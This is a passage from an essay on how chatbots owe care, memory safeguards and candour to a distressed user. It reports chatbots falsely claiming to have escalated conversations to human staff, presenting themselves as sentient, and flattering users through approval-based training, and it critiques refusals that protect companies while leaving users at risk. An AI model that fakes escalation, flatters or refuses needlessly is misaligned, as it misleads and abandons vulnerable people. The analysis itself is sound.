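| Product sold for mental health | The provider claims competence | Protocols that clinicians write and review, with staff to back them up |
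| Any of these with a user who is probably under 18 | Less experience and less power to leave | Tighter limits on risky topics, and encouragement to involve a trusted adult |

A provider can't escape responsibility by not monitoring conversations, so the standard should depend on what a careful provider in its position would have known, as well as what it chose to find out.

### What three companies promise

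OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document describing how their models should behave. A user could fairly hold a company to what it has told the public, although none of these documents is a legal standard of care.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the guidance in its Model Spec under five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a model acts with care if it considers the situation of the people it affects, follows applicable social and "professional norms", and works reliably. Minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, which is close to the legal idea of foreseeable harm. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations and memories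 should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants.

For Maya, this amounts to a promise that the model will consider her circumstances, including what it can see of her past. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum was more specific about distress, which the company wanted ChatGPT to recognise and respond to with care, guiding people towards real-world support. But the phrase "professional norms" does not specify which profession's norms apply when Maya is talking to a work tool at midnight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

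Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed comparison with the previous edition, approves of the five values but points out that they often conflict. The main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for a standard of care because a model could learn more from an example about an ordinary question from someone who sounded hopeless a week ago than from one making the obvious point that a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide.

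Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more openly on judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as her immediate wishes, and to ask what a conscientious professional would do in its position. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping her find other support in her life. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but it should still direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Anthropic generally wants Claude to favour her autonomy. Claude still has to judge what to do when she may be in too low a mood to choose well.

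Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action, in contrast to the Claude constitution's "emphasis on character and virtue", and regrets that OpenAI removed phrases such as "love humanity" as if they were matters of style. A good character may help in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. But an outsider can more easily check whether a model followed a rule, and a family asking what went wrong will want to check. Either way, a company also needs narrower written rules for foreseeable situations such as Maya's.

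Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it sets boundaries for the company's in-house models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document focuses on keeping humans in control and should guide models from 2027. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules might reassure Maya that an assistant wouldn't secretly email her sister if it decided Maya was in danger, but an assistant could obey them all and still answer her carelessly.

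### Protecting a user from her own choice

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill says a passer-by may seize the man if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If crossing is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and then let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

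OpenAI takes a similar position in the new Model Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model can point out consequences the user may have overlooked, for example that she might regret an angry email, and help her reflect. But it shouldn't treat its guess about her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI said it wants models to follow instructions, even when some people would disagree with the result, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

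Protective responses can also insult users. Alberts and colleagues list condescension, such as giving unnecessary help, and infantilization, such as patronizing pity, among the harms a chatbot can cause without using offensive language. They argue that respectful treatment should leave people feeling autonomous, competent and socially valued. A user who receives the same crisis number every time she mentions her divorce is unlikely to feel any of these. Such slights may also add up over months, even if each is trivial. Erickson's AI fiduciary would suggest a gambling hotline only to a user who showed clear signs of a problem, which seems about right.

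Four tests help to decide how far an assistant should go beyond a warning:

- **Severity:** how bad would the harm be?
- **Likelihood:** how probable is it for this user, given what the provider knows?
- **Reversibility:** could she undo it if she changed her mind?
- **Competence to decide:** can she understand the relevant information and weigh it at the moment?

The first two come from Erickson's list. Reversibility matters because a mistake that Maya can correct next week leaves her autonomy mostly intact, while an irreversible one removes later choices. The test of competence comes from medicine. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on whether a person can understand, retain and weigh information and communicate a decision, and no one may treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. An assistant can't assess capacity over text, so it should normally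 assume that an adult is competent, and slow down and ask if it sees signs otherwise.

### Maya asks how to stop her medicine

Suppose that in week seven Maya asks how to stop taking the antidepressant her doctor prescribed after the divorce. Many people ask this because they have side effects or feel better, but Maya might be giving up on treatment.

A decent friend would want to know why. He would remember what she said last week, perhaps ask whether she was all right, and tell her to ring her doctor. He might also give her bad advice by saying that his cousin stopped overnight and was fine.

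A trained volunteer would not discuss the dose. She would ask what had prompted the question and, after hearing that Maya felt hopeless, ask directly whether she was thinking of killing herself. If Maya said no, the volunteer would encourage her to speak to a doctor or pharmacist. Maya would feel heard but would learn nothing about her medicine.

A clinician would ask which drug she was taking, at what dose and for how long, and whether she had thoughts of suicide. He would explain that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms such as dizziness and poor sleep, that people usually reduce the dose in steps, and that depression can return. If stopping made sense, he would write a timetable for reducing the dose and arrange to see her again.

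The four tests support a mixture of these. Withdrawal symptoms are usually temporary, but a suicide attempt may be fatal, and Maya's remark in week six makes that risk higher than it would be for an unknown user. She is an adult with a right to stop treatment, and a low mood doesn't by itself make her incompetent, though it may distort her view of the future. The assistant should therefore give her the clinician's general information, including advice not to stop suddenly and to plan any reduction with her prescriber. It should mention that she said she felt hopeless and ask, in plain words, whether she is having thoughts of suicide. It shouldn't write her a personal timetable, since it can't examine her or follow up. If she says the tablets make her feel sick, it could help her draft a message to her doctor.

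If it refused to discuss medicines, she might well stop taking hers that night without knowing that she should reduce the dose gradually. The refusal would look cautious in the company's records while leaving her at greater risk.

### Whether a chatbot should stand in for care at all

Some critics would reject any standard that lets a chatbot take on part of a carer's work. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that general-purpose chatbots often fail users in complex or high-stakes situations while projecting confidence and authority. A chatbot typically gives a single answer, which hides the choices behind it and rarely prompts the user to dispute it, whereas a search engine shows several sources that a reader can compare. They would prefer tools for particular tasks, with institutions to check them. They also recall that ELIZA troubled its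 creator, Weizenbaum, who thought very short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

The objection is strong against a health service that replaces its counsellors with a chatbot to save money, or a company that advertises one as a therapist. It is weaker against Maya's assistant because she never chose it over a therapist, and a well-designed mental health tool would not have helped her in week six because she wasn't using one. Her provider can't stop people from confiding in a conversational assistant unless it makes the assistant refuse whenever they do.

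The provider also can't settle the standard of care with a disclaimer. Digital Trends' *Microsoft*, a report on the company's 2024 terms of service, quotes its statement that AI services are not "substitutes for professional advice". That is sensible advice to users, but it gives engineers no guidance on what the assistant should do when someone ignores it. Ghosh and colleagues' criticism is more useful because an assistant can present its answer as one view, explain what it doesn't know, and name someone who could check it.

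Other critics worry about too much caution. Someone may have no doctor, be months from the top of a waiting list, or fear that her family will find out. If the assistant replies to every mention of sadness with a phone number, she loses the one place where she was willing to talk. A related problem, according to OpenAI's account of MentalHealthBench, is that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. Companies therefore knew less about how their models handled a difficult relationship or everyday stress, and a company whose models are tested only on emergencies has little reason to get the rest right.

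Companies also have a selfish reason to be too cautious. The previous edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) listed protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit or a newspaper story, while a person who gives up after an unhelpful one rarely complains. A written standard should correct for this by counting needless refusals as failures, just as it counts dangerous replies. It can't weigh the two equally in every case, because an unnecessary phone number does far less damage than encouragement to someone in danger. But a person who doesn't get an answer she needs is also harmed, and she may have nobody else to ask.

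## Designing memory: what to keep, use and forget

A doctor who sees a patient in March and again in April writes a note after the first visit, with the date, what the patient said and what to watch for, and she or a colleague reads it before the second. Without that note, a patient who asked in April how to stop a medicine would get the same answer as anyone else. Maya's provider has the same problem. It has owed her more care since she mentioned hopelessness in week six, but the assistant can act on that remark in week seven only if the software gives it to the model again.

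Good clinical notes are selective. A doctor records a patient's low mood but leaves out most of what she said about her husband, and confidentiality rules limit who may read the notes. An AI provider has to make similar choices for a vast number of users, and software makes nearly all of them.

### How chatbot memory works

A language model doesn't carry anything from one conversation to the next by itself. Each time it replies, it processes a block of text containing the provider's instructions and the conversation so far. Its context window is the most text it can process at once. Memory features all add text to that block, and each could miss the connection between Maya's remark and her question.

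If she had asked her question in the same chat, the remark would probably still have been in the model's context window, although software has to cut or condense the oldest messages when a chat grows too long. But she opened a new chat, which starts without anything she said before.

Many products therefore keep a list of saved facts, such as "User works in accounts", and insert it into later chats. The user can ask for an entry, or the system can add one unprompted. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers and found that the system had added 96% of them unprompted. OpenAI's policy, as the paper describes it, favours lasting details over passing ones and excludes sensitive matters such as health unless the user asks to save them. About half the entries contained psychological information. Of those,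 73% recorded a desire and only 14% an emotion. A list like this is more likely to record that Maya wants to sort out her finances than that she felt hopeless on a Tuesday.

A third method is retrieval, in which software searches old chats and inserts the passages that seem relevant. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the system searches a user's history only when more context is likely to improve the response. Even if a search runs, a practical question about stopping tablets may bring up the chat where Maya asked about side effects but not the one where she said she saw no future for herself.

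The system may also keep a summary of the user and revise it as her life changes. A summary has to leave things out, so Maya's remark could shrink to "has found the divorce difficult", which is true but no longer a warning, or disappear once she starts talking about a new flat. Her settings matter too, because she may have turned memory off months ago while using the assistant for work.

### When long conversations weaken the safeguards

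Keeping a user's remark in the context window may not be enough to ensure that the model responds to it safely. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

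OpenAI also said it was looking for ways to make the model respond properly if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. The following week, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it planned to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By that autumn, the company reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer and harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That is a large improvement if it holds outside the company's own tests, but even a failure rate of a few per cent would matter because so many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT.

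### How safety summaries work

In May 2026, OpenAI described a feature built for almost exactly Maya's situation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls it a "safety summary", a short factual note about something a user said earlier that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. It works in four steps:

1. A user says something in one chat that may bear on her safety or someone else's. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the note.
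2. The system keeps the note for a limited time, separately from the memory it uses for personalization. OpenAI hasn't said how long.
3. In a later chat, the system uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. For now, the feature covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.
4. The model that is talking to the user, which OpenAI has trained to use this context, can then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative.

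Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation it should cover and how long the model should take it into account.

Whether this would help Maya depends on how serious a remark must be for the first model to record it and how long the note lasts, neither of which OpenAI has published. A single remark about hopelessness may not be serious enough, and a note that expired after five days would be gone by week seven. If the note still existed, her question about stopping an antidepressant is the kind of request that should cause the system to retrieve it.

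The reported results are good. In long single conversations that imitated high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning and the later request were in separate chats, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

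OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, which is the main omission. An improvement of 50% could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, and a provider that reached 30% would still fail most of its tests. If the new rate is one and a half times the old one, the old rate can't have been above 67%, because the new one can't be above 100%. The earlier system must have failed at least a third of these tests. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it failed at least half. For the self-harm cases that ran across separate chats, the relative reading gives an earlier failure rate of at least 28%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would have met fewer failures, but they covered the cases the feature is for.

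The average accuracy score also doesn't show how serious the errors were. A mean of 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 5 could come from two thirds of the notes scoring 4 and the rest scoring 5, or from five in six being perfect and one in six being entirely wrong. OpenAI didn't report how often the system writes a note about somebody who was never at risk. That rate matters most to the people wrongly flagged, because the notes would carry over into their later conversations.

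Users can't turn this feature off. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that even a chat set to ignore saved memories can draw on earlier conversations for limited safety purposes. A reasonable argument for this is that Maya may have switched memory off for reasons unrelated to her safety, and that someone planning to hurt herself has a motive to remove the warning. But a person who chooses a temporary chat expects the answer a stranger would get, and if she discovers that the assistant can still draw on what it recorded about her worst week, she may stop confiding in it. The exception seems justified when the possible harm is death and the note is brief and short-lived, but the provider should explain it where users switch memory off, because a sentence on a help page isn't adequate notice for someone in distress.

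### Whether memory makes an assistant more agreeable

Personal context can also make a model more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models the students' histories along with ten personal conflicts from Reddit. In each conflict, the forum had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was at fault.

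Giving the models a memory profile, a short description distilled from the student's chats, raised the share of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The share didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The effects of the full transcripts on the first three models were much smaller, at 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, had more effect than the profile's information. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, became 25 points more agreeable with the full transcripts.

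One weakness of this measure is that agreeing with someone is sometimes correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They sent 3,298 invented messages to 14 models, with and without a paragraph describing the supposed user. The paragraph raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph describing someone else had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. The effect fell to 3.87 points when a long technical conversation separated the paragraph from the question.

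The two studies leave little doubt that a profile can push a model towards agreement, though some models were barely affected. The users were students in one study and fictional people in the other, so neither shows how often this happens to someone like Maya. If her profile records that she feels betrayed by her ex-husband, the assistant may be quicker to approve an unfair email to him. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for correction or disagreement. For example, the assistant can tell Maya that the email misstates a date without knowing about her marriage.

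*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether memory makes people more attached to a chatbot. Its 992 participants discussed relationships with a model every day for five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier sessions, a second group's received a description based on a questionnaire, and a third group's received neither. People felt closer to the model as the days passed, but no more so with memory than without it. Memory also didn't make them accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

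Memory may have affected how much personal information participants shared. All three groups reported similar levels of self-disclosure, but the number of pieces of personal information in their messages grew faster in the group with memory. This was an exploratory result, and the difference in the overall averages (3.34 pieces per session against 3.04) wasn't quite significant after correction. The study also lasted only five days, much less than Maya's six weeks. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on users to notice how much they are sharing.

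### False notes

A mistake in a chatbot's memory can follow a user from chat to chat, much as a doctor's mistaken note can follow a patient between clinics. Dash and colleagues had a model compare each saved entry with everything the user had written. It rated 5% of the entries as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Some of those were probably correct but based on uploaded files, which the rating model couldn't see. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, the system saved that he liked Nirvana.

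A wrong guess about Nirvana harms nobody. But suppose Maya asks about the signs of depression because she is worried about her sister, and the assistant records that Maya is depressed. For months afterwards, it might gently ask about her mood whenever she asked about sleep, and she would have no idea why. A false safety note would be worse, since it could lead the assistant to withhold information she needs.

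Models can also confirm memories they don't have. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions that check whether a model rejects plausible but invented details about the user. If Maya wrote, "You remember my doctor said I could stop these", an agreeable assistant might confirm a conversation that never took place. It should say that it has no record of one.

### Who else can read what she confided

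Providers vary widely in how well they keep users' confidences private. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on Seewa AI, a companion app that its developer had built in three weeks. The app told users that all their conversations were encrypted, but the developer could open every one. Fox News' *AI girlfriend apps leak millions private chats* describes a leak of more than 43 million intimate messages from two other companion apps. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a general-purpose app called Chat & Ask AI exposed hundreds of millions of messages, some of them about suicide.

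A court can also override a provider's promises to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by news publishers, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, 2025). The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), though the *Times* continued to demand some records from the months in between.

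The publishers also obtained conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case. The company had planned to anonymize them before handing them over, but an account of a divorce can identify someone even without her name. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered the company in March 2026 to produce 88 million more output logs.

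A user who deletes a chat should therefore treat the deletion as likely but not certain. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations and for chats it has already separated from the account. Deleting a chat also doesn't delete a fact the system saved from it, so Maya would have to find and remove both.

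Advertising raises a question of loyalty more than security. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads for users on its free and cheaper Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that a user's past chats and memories can help determine which ads she sees if she has personalized advertising switched on. The company doesn't give her conversations to advertisers, shows no ads near discussions of mental health, and lets her turn personalization off.

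These limits are worthwhile, but the mental health rule covers where an advertisement appears. OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear whether something Maya said about loneliness at midnight could influence the advertisements she sees beside a spreadsheet question the next morning. Erickson suggests that a fiduciary assistant could ask the user about her privacy preferences at the start of each conversation, but asking every time would soon annoy people. A flat rule that what users confide never influences advertising would be easier to follow, and Maya wouldn't have to think about it on a bad night.

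### Three kinds of memory

The plaintiffs in *Shamblin* allege that warnings were ignored, while those in *Lyons* allege that delusions were carried into later conversations. These complaints conflict only if a provider keeps everything in one store and uses it for every purpose. A provider that separates its records by purpose can carry a warning into later conversations without the rest.

For Maya's remark, the safety note might read: "On 3 June the user said she felt hopeless about the future. She did not mention suicide." This note gives the date and reports what she said, whereas "User is suicidal" would be a diagnosis that nobody made. It also leaves out the marriage, so a thief or a court that obtained the note would learn less about her.

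The hardest decision is whether Maya may delete the note. Letting her delete it at any time may remove the protection when she most needs it, but never letting her do so would leave her stuck with any mistake. American health privacy rules offer a compromise for medical records: a patient can ask for an amendment and, if the clinic refuses, add a statement of disagreement to the file. A provider could show Maya the note, attach her correction immediately, and have a trained person remove the note if it is wrong, while an accurate note would expire automatically.

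Deleting notes quickly may destroy evidence that a user or her family would need in court. The provider could reduce this loss by logging that a note existed and whether the assistant used it, without keeping the words. The table sets out a design that does this. The 30 days are only a starting point, and clinicians should choose the actual figure.

| | Ordinary facts | Safety notes | Intimate disclosures |
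|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Maya prefers short answers and works in spreadsheets | She said in week six that she felt hopeless | What she said about her marriage |
| Purpose | To save her from repeating herself | To inform later answers that bear on her safety, and nothing else | To continue the conversation in which she said it |
| Lifetime | Until she removes it or it goes out of date | A published period, such as 30 days, which restarts only after a new sign of danger | As long as that chat exists, unless she asks the assistant to remember it elsewhere |
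| Who can read it | The model, and support staff if she reports a fault | The model and a small trained safety team, with a log of each access | The model within that chat, and staff only with her permission or under a legal duty |
| Use for advertising | Only if she agrees | Never | Never |
| Right to see it | Yes, as a complete list | Yes, in the words the model receives | Yes, in the chat itself |
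| Right to correct it | She edits it directly | Her correction appears beside it immediately, and a reviewer removes errors | She can correct it in the chat |
| Right to delete it | At any time | If it is wrong; otherwise it expires | At any time, along with anything the system saved from it |

Under this design, the assistant would start the new chat in week seven with Maya's preference for short answers in its context, but nothing about her marriage. When she asked about the antidepressant, it would retrieve the note from the week before and could then ask how she was. It would still miss the connection if she had confided in one company's chatbot and asked another's about the antidepressant.

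## Designing candour: what a chatbot must tell its user

Candour means telling users the truth about the system and their own situation, even when it is unwelcome. A doctor who notices a suspicious mole but says nothing because the patient is already anxious has failed her without lying. Maya's assistant would fail her in the same way if it retrieved the note about her hopelessness and then told her only what she wanted to hear. For a designer, candour divides into five duties: the assistant should be truthful about what it is, what it can and can't do, how sound the user's belief or plan seems, what it got wrong, and whose interests it serves.

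### What the system is

If Maya asks at midnight whether anyone is there, the assistant should tell her truthfully that no person is. It shouldn't claim to be human or to have missed her. Some chatbots go much further. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

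California and New York rely partly on reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but most users know this and can become attached anyway. Fraser and colleagues compare these attachments to long-distance relationships, in which strong bonds can grow from phone calls or letters alone.

Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't protect people's judgment from flattery. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 801 people read advice about a quarrel. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of it. Participants trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but flattering advice swayed them just as much.

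Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, argue that users learn to discount disclaimers, partly out of habit and partly because the conversation seems to contradict them. A warning that always precedes a fluent, attentive reply becomes a "ritualised preface". In their sample dialogue, a user says the chatbot understands her better than anyone. It answers that it doesn't understand things as people do, but is glad to have helped. She decides that it must be limited in what it is allowed to say, and so takes the denial as evidence of a hidden mind. They call this a double bind, because leaving feels like losing a relationship, but staying means setting aside what she knows about the system.

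This is a philosophical argument with illustrations, and it doesn't show how often users reason this way. Brosnahan and Lipińska also accept that most people treat the system as a tool and come to no harm. But their argument plausibly explains why a reminder every few hours would do little for someone already attached. A provider should keep the disclosure, because it costs almost nothing and protects the few who would otherwise be deceived, but it can't rely on it to protect anyone else.

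Brosnahan and Lipińska would prefer chatbots not to simulate capacities they lack, and see a problem even in phrases such as "I think". That seems stricter than necessary. It matters more that the assistant states a limit when the user needs to know about it. Maya can act on being told "I can't see you, and I can't ring anyone", but "As an AI language model" at the top of a recipe doesn't help anyone.

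### What the system can and can't do

If an assistant promises to remind Maya about a meeting with her lawyer but cannot send reminders, she may miss the meeting. Such a false promise is far more dangerous when someone has asked for help.

Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and other work tasks. He used it as a tool for nearly two years, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his suit against OpenAI. It later convinced him that he had made mathematical breakthroughs. When he began to doubt them, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. Futurism reproduces its answers, which stated that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review" and that the company's safety teams would read the session.

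These assurances were false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcripts and found that ChatGPT had made such claims repeatedly, as Fortune (2025) reports. According to Adler, ChatGPT couldn't trigger a human review and had no way of knowing whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation.

Zane Shamblin, whose parents brought *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, received a similar message in July 2025, earlier in the month he died by suicide at 23. Deseret News (2025) reports that after he wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied that it was "letting a human take over from here" and told him to "hang tight". When he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it couldn't. CNN, which reviewed the conversations, reported in a story published by KTVZ that on the night he died, ChatGPT gave him a suicide hotline number only after about four and a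 half hours. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his death, a claim on which no court has ruled.

A false assurance of this kind is worse than silence. If a bystander at a road accident says he has called an ambulance, nobody else calls one. A person who believes that a trained human is on the way may stop looking for one, and she can't check whether the claim is true. In American law, someone who undertakes a rescue without a duty to do so can become liable if the other person relies on it and he carries it out carelessly. A company whose chatbot announces a rescue that nobody has begun would struggle to argue that it had no more duty to the user than a bystander.

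When an assistant falsely says "I've escalated this to our team", the cause is probably that a language model produces text that fits the situation, and a support agent would typically write that. The provider can control such claims with ordinary software. The assistant should say that it has contacted someone only if the system has returned a confirmation, and a separate check can block any message that claims contact without one. If the provider's staff sometimes review conversations, the assistant could say, "I can't alert anyone myself, and I don't know whether anyone will read this, so please don't wait for them."

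### How training on approval produces flattery

Suppose Maya writes a furious email to her ex-husband and asks an assistant whether it's fair. If it isn't, candour requires the assistant to tell her. This duty is harder to build into a model than the others because the usual training can make the model less candid.

Training favours answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the pleasant one. Software scores the model's answers, and some of the scores come from a preference model, which predicts the answer people would choose. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which preference models often favoured convincingly written flattery over correct answers. The trained model flatters because flattering answers scored well, which doesn't require any wish to please.

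Providers usually combine several scores, so the weight on each one matters. In a simple version with two scores, where *w* is the weight on quality:

total = *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × approval

Suppose a candid answer to Maya scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w*, the weight on quality, is 0.8 and approval gets the remaining 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.78 to 0.58. If *w* falls to 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, so the model flatters Maya even though nobody instructed it to.

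OpenAI made a mistake of this kind on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the lawsuits against the company. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a score based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

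Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests that governed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Their approval was a poor check for sycophancy, because user approval had helped to cause the problem. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call", and promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over bad behaviour even when users liked the model.

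OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also pointed out that one default personality can't suit 500 million people a week. That is a good reason to let people choose between chatty and dry answers, but not to let anyone's answers become less true.

### How common flattery is

Withdrawing one update didn't end the problem. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on three sets of messages. For the first, they chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average. The second set contained statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The third contained ordinary requests for advice. The models approved of what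 the user had done or planned far more often than human respondents, who did so 39% of the time.

The forum's verdict isn't always right, but the researchers found similar results when they used other people's judgments. A greater limitation is the age of the models, which included GPT-4o, now several generations old. The Meta study of personalization found that the problem varies widely among newer models, so a provider can't claim that flattery is unavoidable.

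### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people would have judged them to be in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares those who received flattery with those who received criticism.

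| Experiment | What the researchers also varied | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | Warm or machine-like tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, 801 people | Supposed author, human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, 800 people | Nothing else | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. One reason may be that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

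The result for real disputes is the most relevant to Maya and also the smallest. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from flattery, because the criticism may have lowered people's belief that they were right. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants tended to read neutrality as approval. They measured people's intentions just after reading, not whether anyone later made peace.

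In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and they followed people for longer. In their main study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or talked to no chatbot. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and this seemed to explain much of the drop in satisfaction.

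A fifth of a point is a small effect, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory. But the effect appeared after only three weeks, with a chatbot that kept no memory between sessions. Maya has been talking to her chatbot for longer than that, and it may keep a memory of their conversations.

People also like being flattered. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated flattering replies higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Many called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three unlabelled styles, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

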